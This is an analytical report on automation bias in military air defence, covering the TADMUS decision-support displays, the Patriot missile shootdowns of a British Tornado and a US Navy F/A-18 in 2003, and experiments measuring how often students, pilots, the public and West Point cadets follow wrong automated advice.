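The track priority list ranked the contacts and showed the next action for each, how urgent that action was, and the latest alert. It was the officer's main protection against overlooking a contact, because the track history showed only the one he had selected. If another aircraft began to descend, he would depend on the software to alert him, which it did when an event met preset criteria. If the descent was too gradual to meet those criteria, he might not notice it until he next selected that aircraft.

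### Showing reasons or giving orders

Engineers who study how people use machines distinguish status displays from command displays. A command display gives the user an instruction, such as "engage track 7013". A status display shows the facts that bear on the decision, for example that track 7013 is inbound, descending and within range to launch an Exocet. The user must still choose an action, but can see what might justify it.

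Hutchins and colleagues favoured status displays, citing research by Andre and Wickens in which people who used them understood the state of a system more accurately. In Andre and Wickens's view, this was because the user of a command display has to work backwards from the recommendation. A careful captain who is told to engage will want to list the reasons before he gives the order, so he must collect the data the software has already used. A display that starts with the data saves him that step and gives him a chance to notice a wrong recommendation.

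In *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System* (Rummel, 1995), experienced captains and tactical action officers compared early versions of the system's windows. They said they wanted access to the raw data when deciding whether to engage. They expected to use the system in different ways, and Rummel sorted them into "analysts", "validaters" and "reluctant users".

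In 1993, Hutchins and Kowalski planned to reduce clutter by having the software display only the contacts that might matter. If the software had wrongly left out an aircraft, nothing on that display would have alerted the officer to it. By 1996 the designers had decided that the system should not filter the data.

The prototype still displayed more than status information. Its response manager combined the two kinds of display by naming an action and showing the range at which it was timely. The track summary included a threat assessment, and the priority list ranked aircraft by their judged importance. Officers who used the prototype later asked to be able to override its priorities and threat assessments. This was reasonable, because a ranking influences where people look even when every reading remains available.

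The main argument for displaying commands instead of reasons is that reasons take time to read. A crew with seconds to release decoys against an incoming missile may do better with a plain instruction. Reasons are more useful to a captain deciding whether to fire on a silent aircraft 30 miles away, who also has more to lose if the instruction is wrong.

### The test with eight teams

Morrison and colleagues compared the prototype with existing displays in a study of eight expert teams, concentrating on the captain and the tactical action officer. Each team worked through four scenarios, two with its usual displays alone and two with the prototype added, for a total of 32 runs. The order varied between teams so that practice or a difficult scenario would not consistently favour one arrangement. The scenarios simulated peacekeeping missions with many contacts, little time and considerable ambiguity.

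At set points in each run, the researchers asked the officers which contacts mattered most and compared their answers with the choices of five independent experts. They also recorded what the officers said, and other experts scored the officers' actions.

| Measure | Result with the prototype |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified early and midway | Significantly more |
| Critical contacts identified late | About the same |
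| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Warnings and radar illumination | No difference |
| Messages exchanging sensor data | Significantly fewer |
| Share of messages about critical contacts | Slightly higher, but not significantly |

"Significantly" here means that a difference this large would occur less than one time in 20 if the prototype had no effect. The first result is the most useful, because an officer who recognises a dangerous contact earlier has more options, whereas by late in a scenario these contacts tended to be obvious on any display. The prototype was also a tool that officers would use. Observers who checked once a minute found them looking at it 66% of the time, and the officers rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7.

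The findings on communication are less consistent. The paper's abstract reports that teams using the prototype sent significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, but in the detailed results the significant drop is in messages exchanging sensor data, and clarification messages as a whole show no difference. Among the clarification messages, teams asked less often about speed, altitude, IFF readings, radar signals and the overall picture. They asked just as often where a track was on the map and how an aircraft had responded to a warning, neither of which the prototype showed. This pattern is fairly persuasive evidence that the new screens reduced the need to ask about the information they displayed.

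Morrison and colleagues give significance tests without effect sizes, but one can be calculated for the drop in sensor-data messages. The reported t statistic of 2.16 with 15 degrees of freedom implies 16 pairs of values. Dividing 2.16 by the square root of 16 gives 0.54, so the average reduction was about half the standard deviation of the paired differences. The 95% margin of error is about 0.53 either way, so the true effect could be twice as large or close to zero. The same calculation for the share of messages about critical contacts gives 0.24, with a margin that easily includes zero.

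Even these margins may be too narrow. Sixteen pairs from only eight teams means two pairs per team, and two results from the same officers are not independent. If each team is treated as one case, even a result of seven teams improving and one getting worse would not be statistically significant, because a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

The scoring was also uncertain. Experts in the 1996 study rated defensive actions with a modified version of an existing index of team performance. In 1999, other TADMUS researchers reported that getting raters to agree on that index was a major challenge, and they redesigned it. The experts in the 1996 study also doubted whether warnings and illumination were good measures, since a captain with a clear picture might sensibly avoid provoking an aircraft. The study found no difference on these measures, which could mean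 that the prototype didn't help or that the measures were poor.

### How far simulator results carry

The eight-team study supports the limited conclusion that experienced officers in a crowded simulated scenario noticed important contacts sooner and defended their ship more promptly when they had the prototype. Several measures moved in the expected direction, so luck is unlikely to explain them all. However, they are not independent evidence, because a team that spots an aircraft earlier will tend to defend against it earlier too. It is also unclear which module helped, because the researchers lacked the resources to test them individually.

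The experiment offers almost no evidence about the rare disaster that prompted the research. Even if none of the 16 runs with the prototype ended in a shot at a harmless aircraft, the true rate could be as high as 17%, at the usual 95% confidence. To show that the rate was below one in 1,000, the researchers would have needed about 3,000 runs without one such shot. At 25 minutes per run, the length of the baseline scenarios, that would have taken 1,250 hours in the simulator.

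Conditions at sea also differ from those in the laboratory. The scenario generator fed data directly into the prototype. On a ship, the modules would depend on sensors, operators and data links, and would display a wrong identity as clearly as a correct one. The officers in the study also knew they were in an experiment and that something would soon happen. The scenarios did not reproduce the hours of ordinary traffic that a watch officer may go through before the one contact that matters.

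A better test would put deliberate errors into the data, such as a reply attached to the wrong aircraft, and measure how often officers caught them with each display. It would also count the harmless aircraft they prepared to engage, because a tool that makes crews act earlier against attackers could also make them act earlier against airliners. Measuring only prompt defence would not reveal this.

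### The revised display and its users

The researchers used the results to design a second version, DSS-2. They dropped the comparison to normal values, which officers had disliked and had not used as intended. This left no module dedicated to the need it had served. They also joined the system to the map, because officers had found it awkward to identify a contact on one display and then find it on another.

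Several features were meant to help officers follow changes over time and notice neglected contacts. An arrow beside the altitude showed whether an aircraft was climbing, level or descending. A row of buttons along the bottom of DSS-2 showed the main readings for the most urgent contacts, and their order changed as priorities changed. Morrison and colleagues expected this movement to catch the eye of an officer who had become fixed on one aircraft. Each alert showed its age instead of the time it occurred, so the officer did not have to work out how old it was.

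These features are meant to help officers notice changes that happen while they are looking elsewhere. People are poor at this, and better graphs of a single contact cannot solve the problem, because an officer returning from an interruption may not know that there is anything to look for. A history that appears only when he selects a contact helps him interpret a change he already suspects. To discover a change he doesn't suspect, he needs a cue that covers all the contacts and stays visible until he looks back. Too many cues would clutter the display, so designers have to choose which changes to mark, which brings back some of the filtering the TADMUS designers had tried to avoid.

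The second version, DSS-2, was not easy to use. Schmorrow (1998), in *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, set three targets: users should complete 90% of their tasks, rate the system at least "somewhat easy" to use and be at least "somewhat satisfied" with it. The tasks were basic, such as finding a track number, reading a bearing and range, or judging whether an aircraft was within firing range. DSS-2 met only the satisfaction target. All the participants nevertheless said they enjoyed working with it and believed it would be a significant step forward.

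This is a warning about relying on officers' opinions, including their high ratings of the first version. People can like a display even when they cannot reliably find what they need on it. Schmorrow tested the interface, not tactical judgement, so his results do not contradict the gains in the eight-team study. They do suggest that the display could have helped more if users had understood all of its buttons and symbols.

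### Training the whole team

A display for two officers leaves out the people who supply most of their information. For example, it could not ensure that anyone acted on the reports that Hutchins and Kowalski's teams had ignored. TADMUS therefore also developed training. Johnston, Paris and Smith write in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that earlier experiments had shown improvements from the training and the display system separately. Most of the training experiments used teams of three or five people.

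Their own project combined the two. The complete set of TADMUS courses would have taken about 12½ hours, so they selected 5½ hours of material. Students first spent 2½ hours on a computer course in decision making, then half an hour on teamwork, which covered how people exchange information, communicate, support one another and take the lead. They spent the remaining 2½ hours on two practice scenarios with briefings and debriefings. An instructor led the first debriefing. The student playing the captain led the second, in which the team had to recall specific moments when it had worked well or badly.

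Here, an instructor could instead use the display system to replay a scenario and pause at a difficult moment. One such moment arises because the rules of engagement required a crew to check that an inbound aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it, but in the Gulf an aircraft might be able to fire before it got that far. If a ship is 25 miles off the coast, an aircraft carrying an Exocet with a 38-mile range is within launch range as it crosses the shoreline, and is only 13 miles away when it leaves territorial airspace. No display can remove that conflict, but a team can at least discuss it beforehand and agree on what to do in the meantime, such as turning the ship or preparing decoys.

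The researchers planned to compare eight six-person teams that received both the training and the display system with eight that received neither. Even a clear difference would not show whether the training or the displays had caused it. Five other teams had used the display system without the training in 1998, but mainly to help the researchers refine their procedure. The participants were students preparing to become department heads. They were less experienced than the experts in the earlier test, so they may have had more to gain. When Johnston and colleagues described the project in 1999, four teams had completed it.

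The training came closer to everyday use at sea than the displays did. Researchers adapted the teamwork course for instructors aboard ships. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe the TADMUS Integrated Trainer, a self-paced program produced when smaller budgets and crews and more overseas operations had shifted the emphasis to training on board. The display system was still a prototype in September 1998, ten years after the loss of Flight 655, and a formal test aboard a ship was planned for the following year. In *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* (1998), its developers, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, acknowledged that they still had significant work to do on how to design such systems and train people to use them.

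## Why did Patriot crews fire on allied aircraft in 2003?

The TADMUS researchers wanted officers to see the evidence for an identification, but during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system saw mainly a symbol. The computer classified each track and drew the symbol, and an operator who doubted it had to call up the track's speed and other data separately. Ten days apart, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 that appeared on their screens as enemy missiles, killing three airmen. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that he mistook for an enemy one.

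### The Tornado, 23 March

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry into its loss. At 02:48 local time the pilot had just begun his descent and was at about 17,900 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight towards the battery. The crew queried the track by IFF, received no reply and fired. Both men in the Tornado died instantly.

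The battery's main task was to protect ground troops from missiles, but its rules of engagement also allowed it to fire in self-defence. The board found that the crew had complied with these rules, and US Central Command, which ran the war, agreed. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command's investigators found no negligence.

Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The British board put it at about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds, while The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from when the system classified the aircraft to its destruction. These may be different intervals, since the three minutes include the missile's flight. The British figure has the best support, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements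 from witnesses in both forces. The board also concluded that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, whose flight path was about to change enough for the computer to reclassify it.

IFF failed on both the Patriot battery and the Tornado. The battery could send queries in the encrypted Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The Tornado's transponder had a fault. Ground crew had tested its Mode 4 before engine start and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power supply failure, and the cockpit warning did not cover every such failure. The coalition had a procedure for aircraft without IFF, but a crew could use it only if they knew their IFF had failed.

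The board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor. The codes would have helped only if the faulty transponder could still reply in Mode 1, and a complete loss of power would have stopped it from replying in either mode.

The crew was also isolated because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, which the board thought might explain why the codes never arrived. The board also thought that a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have recognised the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The planners who wrote the return procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or which areas their missiles covered. The pilot followed the published speeds and heights, which took him towards a battery that was free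 to fire.

### How a flight path can make an aircraft a missile

A radar measures where an object is and how it moves. Patriot's software classifies the object by comparing those measurements with stored limits. The Cove lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the things the software analyses. If a track meets all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, the computer labels it as one.

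Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule covers any track that flies faster than 300 knots, is descending, points within 5 degrees of the battery and sends no valid IFF reply. A jet that sends no valid reply while descending at 400 knots towards a runway beyond the battery meets every condition. When the pilot turns 10 degrees, the jet no longer meets the heading condition. Raising the minimum speed to 1,000 knots would exclude the jet, but also any slower missile the enemy might have.

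The Army had set the limits wide enough to cover anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The British board concluded that the limits should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The computer had already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for labelling the Tornado. When the crew queried the aircraft and got no reply, they therefore gained little further evidence that the label was correct.

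Even a very accurate classifier could have produced a high proportion of false alarms in that airspace. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mislabelled one sortie in 4,600 as a missile, the crews would have seen as many false missiles as real ones. The board estimated that the 60 or so deployed Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft.

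### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

Two days after the loss of the Tornado, an F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had targeted him. According to the AI Incident Database, he assumed it was an enemy radar and fired a missile at it. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student presentation at MIT, dates the incident to 25 March. The missile injured nobody. Robert Riggs, a television reporter with the Patriot troops, said they thought they were under Iraqi mortar attack.

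Much like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, the pilot knew that something was threatening him but had not established whose it was, and he had reason to think that waiting was dangerous. A reliable way for Patriot units and aircraft to share their positions might have protected both.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

After a Patriot unit shot down the Tornado, Patriot units began leaving their launchers on standby. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

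Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s near Karbala, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to its battalion's control centre, where the staff also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, nearer the front, detected what its crew took for a missile, and they concluded that it was aimed at them. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these reports made all three crews "increasingly confident". *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) cites unnamed Army sources who said that the display showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact at the second battery's position.

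Accounts differ on whether the control centre ordered the launch. According to The Washington Post, the centre ordered the battery to fire two missiles. In Hawley's account, the centre's tactical director said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the battery should prepare, but did not know or had forgotten that it was in automatic mode, in which the first available launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. Riggs's sources describe the same sequence. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigation's statement that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", which is closer to Hawley's version. It also reports that someone violated procedures. According to Riggs, investigators could not replay the engagement because the battalion's data recorders were not working.

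If Hawley is right, the precaution adopted after the Tornado was shot down contributed to the second loss. Crews withheld permission to fire with the same launcher setting they used to prepare to fire, so an officer could not do one without affecting the other.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had acted as the Army had trained them to. Central Command later announced that it would take no disciplinary action.

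The crew could have checked whether the track was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriots launched before anyone did. According to Riggs's sources, another battery about 100 miles to the south saw the classification of White's lead aircraft change from unknown contact to ballistic missile. That battery also had orders to launch, but its officers had more time because they were further back, and they examined the flight data and held their fire. This account rests on anonymous sources, but if it is accurate, the system already had the information that could have saved White.

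### How several radars can create a false track

Hawley writes that the Patriots were responding to a false missile track caused by electromagnetic interference between radars. In his account, the interceptor, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target, searched for a ballistic missile and detected the F/A-18 instead. Central Command's summary, however, states that operators mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, but does not explain how.

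The two versions may be compatible. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), suggested that batteries close together had picked up one another's signals, and that their computers had then associated the resulting false targets with real aircraft nearby. This was his conjecture and not an official finding, but the basic physics is simple. A radar sends a pulse, times the echo and calculates the range as

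range = speed of light × time ÷ 2

A radar echo that returns after 1,000 microseconds comes from an object 150 kilometres away. If the receiver processes another radar's pulse as its own echo, the range it calculates is meaningless. The two radars are not synchronised, so the measured delay can drift. A drift of 7 microseconds each second makes the false object appear to move at about 1 kilometre per second, three times the speed of sound and roughly as fast as the Iraqi missiles flew. Engineers design receivers to reject other radars' signals, so this should happen rarely, but even a rare fault matters when dozens of radars operate for weeks.

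Two radars can also report different positions for the same real aircraft. If one radar is misaligned by one degree, its reported position for an aircraft 60 miles away will be off by about a mile. Software that combines the reports must then determine whether they describe one aircraft or two. The Defense Science Board concluded that the ability to match tracks from different sensors was "simply not there".

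The second battery's report was weaker support for the first than it seemed, because both batteries may have been receiving the same interference or applying the same rules to the same aircraft.

The Army had some warning about false missile tracks before the invasion. Riggs watched crews in Kuwait deal with them repeatedly, and the crews said they had never seen them before. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. According to an internal Army report, posted online by mistake, a battery in Jordan had also had false tracks, but nobody had told units in Kuwait. Raytheon's training simulator could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them.

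### Hawley's explanation

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory why Patriot operators had trusted the system so completely. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The psychologist John Hawley, who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led a team that read the investigators' files, interviewed specialists and observed training.

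The team's best-known figure is that 18% of Patriot engagements by American units, two out of 11, were attacks on friendly aircraft. If we treat each engagement as an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%, so we cannot use the figure to predict how often Patriot would make this mistake in another war. It also omits the false tracks on which crews held fire. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that crews let six more Iraqi missiles pass because of where they were predicted to land. The two losses amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. The 18% figure justified an investigation, but it does not show why the crews fired on friendly aircraft.

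Hawley attributed the firings to what he called "undisciplined automation". Designers had automated whatever they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. Neither the software upgrades nor the training dealt with this properly, and everyone assumed, without testing it, that the operators would catch the errors.

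The history of Patriot's automatic mode helps to explain why crews fired on allied aircraft. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little friendly traffic to hit. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use the mode. That changed after 1991, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army claimed great success. A congressional panel later concluded that Patriot had downed no more than four of 47 Scuds, according to MIT Technology Review. By then, Hawley writes, the Army had become complacent, and it went on to reduce its crews' training and experience.

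The Army's board criticised training built on "rote drills". Crews learned to react fast, engage early and trust the system, but had little practice in judging whether it was wrong. Units also tended to put inexperienced people at the consoles. Hawley concluded that the operators had shown automation bias.

He later argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if someone has to press the button. If the crew approves every target the computer proposes, it will make the same errors as the computer would alone. Human approval adds a safeguard only if the crew can recognise some of the wrong proposals and has time to reject them.

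Crews did reject some of the system's identifications. One battery held fire on White's lead aircraft. According to Riggs's sources, the battery that had shot White down saw 15 supposed missiles at once the next day. It had lost contact with the control centre and had authority to fire, but held fire because its officers no longer trusted the display. They had received no new training, but had learned from shooting White down that the system could be wrong. This supports Hawley's criticism of the Army for teaching crews to trust the system. It also suggests that a plain warning might have helped before any new course did.

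Another weakness of Hawley's team as a source on causes is that it already knew the outcome when it set out to explain how the Army had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable. It also did not systematically compare these crews with others that had made no mistake. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic operation in 1992, which makes his argument more credible as a prediction but also means he was hardly a neutral judge of it.

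### How much IFF, data links and deployment explain

The British board described the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, but criticised their training for covering generic threats and not false alarms. It listed training as one of eight contributory factors, which also included the Tornado's transponder, its route and the battery's isolation. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, stressed that no single cause was to blame.

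The Defense Science Board first criticised IFF. Mode 4 had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Its second criticism was that the links between Patriot and other systems, such as radar aircraft and Aegis ships, were so limited that a battery could be "very much alone". Its third, which was close to Hawley's, was that Patriot operated largely automatically. That would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. John Pike, a defence analyst, added that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together.

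These explanations do not fit both losses equally well. The table shows what each remedy would probably have achieved. The judgements about the F/A-18 depend on Hawley's account of a false track being correct.

| Remedy | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| A valid Mode 4 reply | Would have prevented the classification, according to the British board | Doubtful, because the reply would have belonged to the aircraft and not to the false track |
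| A full link to battalion headquarters | Would probably have helped the crew recognise a friend | Little help, because the battalion shared the mistake |
| Tighter limits for classifying missiles | Would probably have excluded the aircraft | Uncertain, because a false track can move like a missile |
| Requiring consent for each shot | Probably no help, because the crew decided to fire | Would have prevented a launch that nobody intended |
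| Time and training to check the flight data | Would probably have helped | Would probably have helped, as it did the battery further south |

Better IFF is the most direct way to prevent a loss like the Tornado's, but it might not have saved White. Checking the data could have helped in both cases, but only if the crews had time, and a crew that really is under missile attack may be killed while checking.

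### What the Army changed

The quickest change came after White's death, when the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from an Air Force controller. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get that approval. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles in that war, so the arrangement was not tested. The Air Force still held the authority to approve shots when Hawley wrote in 2017.

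The Army then added a setting called Weapon Safe, which prevents an automatic launch until an operator explicitly agrees to it (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Unlike the improvised standby setting, it lets the crew keep the launchers ready. The Army also tried a larger battalion command post, modelled on the CIC of an Aegis cruiser, because it no longer thought two people in a van should conduct engagements alone. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure.

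Training proved harder to change. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) recommended that crews first master routine operations and then practise unfamiliar situations in which the automation might be wrong, with detailed feedback. The obstacles they identified were too little time in training and in the job, the branch's traditional training methods, and trainees' lack of motivation to become experts.

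Little had changed by the time of a 2006 test of new Patriot software. The unit had completed its preparatory courses without reaching the required performance. Hawley reports that crews again attacked simulated friendly aircraft during the test and that dropped or wrongly matched tracks were "all-too-frequent", but he gives no counts. Because the crews were poorly prepared, the test could not separate software faults from training faults. The Army's request to release the software mostly ignored these problems.

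Hawley's team also ran a training demonstration with soldiers from an operational unit, using expert instructors and repeated practice on difficult cases, and the results were positive. Units could later obtain the training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the method of instruction, which the team considered more important. After another operational test, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester reported that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

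By 2017, trainees were practising scenarios similar to the 2003 incidents and learning how to question the system's classifications. But the courses were not much longer, and the Army still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Hawley reported that crews in operational tests kept making the same kinds of mistake, particularly when events did not go as scripted.

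## How far do people rely on an automated identification when it is wrong?

Hawley's finding of automation bias among Patriot crews rests on two disasters. Such cases cannot show how often crews accept a wrong label, because hardly anyone investigates the occasions when an operator notices the mistake. Researchers can insert false labels in an experiment and count how many people act on them. The participants in these experiments have mostly been members of the public and students, with some pilots and, in 2025, army cadets.

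### What counts as relying too much

Automation bias takes two forms. In a commission error, a person acts on a false cue, for example by firing on an airliner that the computer has labelled hostile. In an omission error, a person misses a problem, such as an aircraft diving towards the ship, because the machine did not flag it.

An operator can follow a wrong label without being biased. Suppose an aid is right 98% of the time, an operator working alone is right 85% of the time, and he has no other evidence and no time to get any. He should follow the aid, even though he will be wrong in 2% of cases. His trust is justified because it matches the aid's accuracy. It would be bias if he had evidence against the label, or could have obtained it in time, and did not use it. Bias is therefore hard to prove after a real incident, because investigators may disagree about how much time and evidence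 the crew had.

Complacency means checking the machine less often than its error rate warrants. A complacent operator may go years without making an error as a result, so researchers have to measure how often people check as well as how often they err. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found complacency mainly when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed for their attention. Researchers differ on how to distinguish complacency from automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, whereas others count both as automation bias.

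People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a machine that is right. This is under-reliance, which AI researchers often call algorithm aversion, and repeated false alarms can teach people to do it. In 2003, the officers of a Patriot battery distrusted their display and held fire on 15 supposed missiles. If one had been real, their distrust could have killed soldiers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give USS Vincennes as another example, claiming that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this. But Aegis could not recognise an aircraft's type, so there was no correct identification for the crew to reject. Aegis did show correctly that the aircraft was climbing, but five people in the CIC reported that it was descending.

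### Students with an unreliable monitor

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer monitoring aid with people who did not. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, details what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point.

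Half the students had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding to them. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could make mistakes, but said the gauges and map were always correct. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events (3%), while those with it missed 2.44 (41%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

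These students relied too heavily on the aid even though they underestimated it. On average, they thought it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Students who said the aid let them hand over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

Students still did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for those without it. They got about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events right, and about six fewer of the 12 where the aid failed. At those rates, the aid would do more harm than good only if it failed on more than about one event in five. But this calculation treats all errors as equal, and in air defence, labelling routine traffic promptly does not make up for shooting down an airliner.

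### Pilots and a false fire warning

Professional pilots have made a similar error. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display gave a false engine fire message. Researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire, but virtually all the pilots still shut down an engine. Afterwards they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

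Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. This is a problem for accident investigators, who depend heavily on what crews say they saw. Crew members may sincerely report seeing a sign that confirmed a warning when they had inferred it from the warning itself.

The fire experiment is only loosely comparable to a decision to shoot. An airliner can fly on its remaining engines, so a pilot may regard shutting one down as a low-risk precaution, but a missile strike cannot be undone. The experiment still shows that people can know the rule for checking a warning, agree with it and not apply it.

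### Aids for choosing and identifying targets

Two experiments came closer to military work, although neither tested a working air defence crew. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 participants decide which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. An automated aid only organised the relevant information in some conditions and recommended a choice in others. It was right either 80% or 60% of the time. When it was right, participants decided faster. Failures of the 80% aid reduced accuracy more when it recommended choices than when it organised information. Failures of the 60% aid reduced accuracy in both cases. The researchers advised designers who cannot guarantee correct recommendations to let users inspect the raw data, which officers in the TADMUS studies had also asked for.

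Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied a rifle-mounted version of IFF for infantry, which reports "unknown" if it gets no reply from the person in the soldier's sights. Twenty-four participants used a simulated version at different levels of reliability, and the researchers told half of them the level. Those who knew it adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately. Overall, participants' trust in the device's feedback predicted how far they relied on it, but their beliefs about its reliability did not.

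### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

In the largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Participants learned to classify pictures of aircraft by wing taper, wing tip and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they made ten identifications in 10 or 7 seconds each, with some features partly or wholly hidden. After each one, they usually saw a recommendation attributed to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

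Participants changed 23% of their answers. Their response to AI advice depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. Those with the least switched about 20% of the time, those in the middle 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little.

However, the study's main measure counts switches to the right answer and switches to the wrong one alike, so a higher rate of switching does not by itself show more bias. The participants were also poor at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct out of five practice aircraft, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to resist advice.

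In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were no older than 25. This time they counted errors, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice score, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and the survey group 18.2%. The unadjusted figures are lower, at 3.9% and 9.0%, apparently because they are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

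The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that aversion was far more common than bias. These findings are doubtful because the analysis seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right and kept his answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The cadets made 1,180 identifications in the easier rounds, and about 520 of these should have come with AI advice, which is almost exactly the 516 trials in the analysis.

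The evidence that cadets and the public differ is stronger than the evidence for why they differ. Cadets study military technology and AI, but the experiment did not vary their training. They were also better at the task, getting 77% right during practice against the public's 52%, and they took the survey three years later, after AI tools had become familiar. The adjustment accounts for the practice scores but not the year or the participants' countries. Horowitz, who worked on both studies, told Defense One (2026) that the result suggests training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

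The rates from these experiments are far apart:

| Participants | False advice | What they could check it against | How often they followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | An instruction to press a button | Gauges and a map that were always right | 65% |
| Pilots | An engine fire message | Five other signs of fire | Nearly always |
| Public aged 25 or under | An AI identification of an aircraft | A picture of the aircraft | About 18% |
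| West Point cadets | An AI identification of an aircraft | A picture of the aircraft | About 8% |

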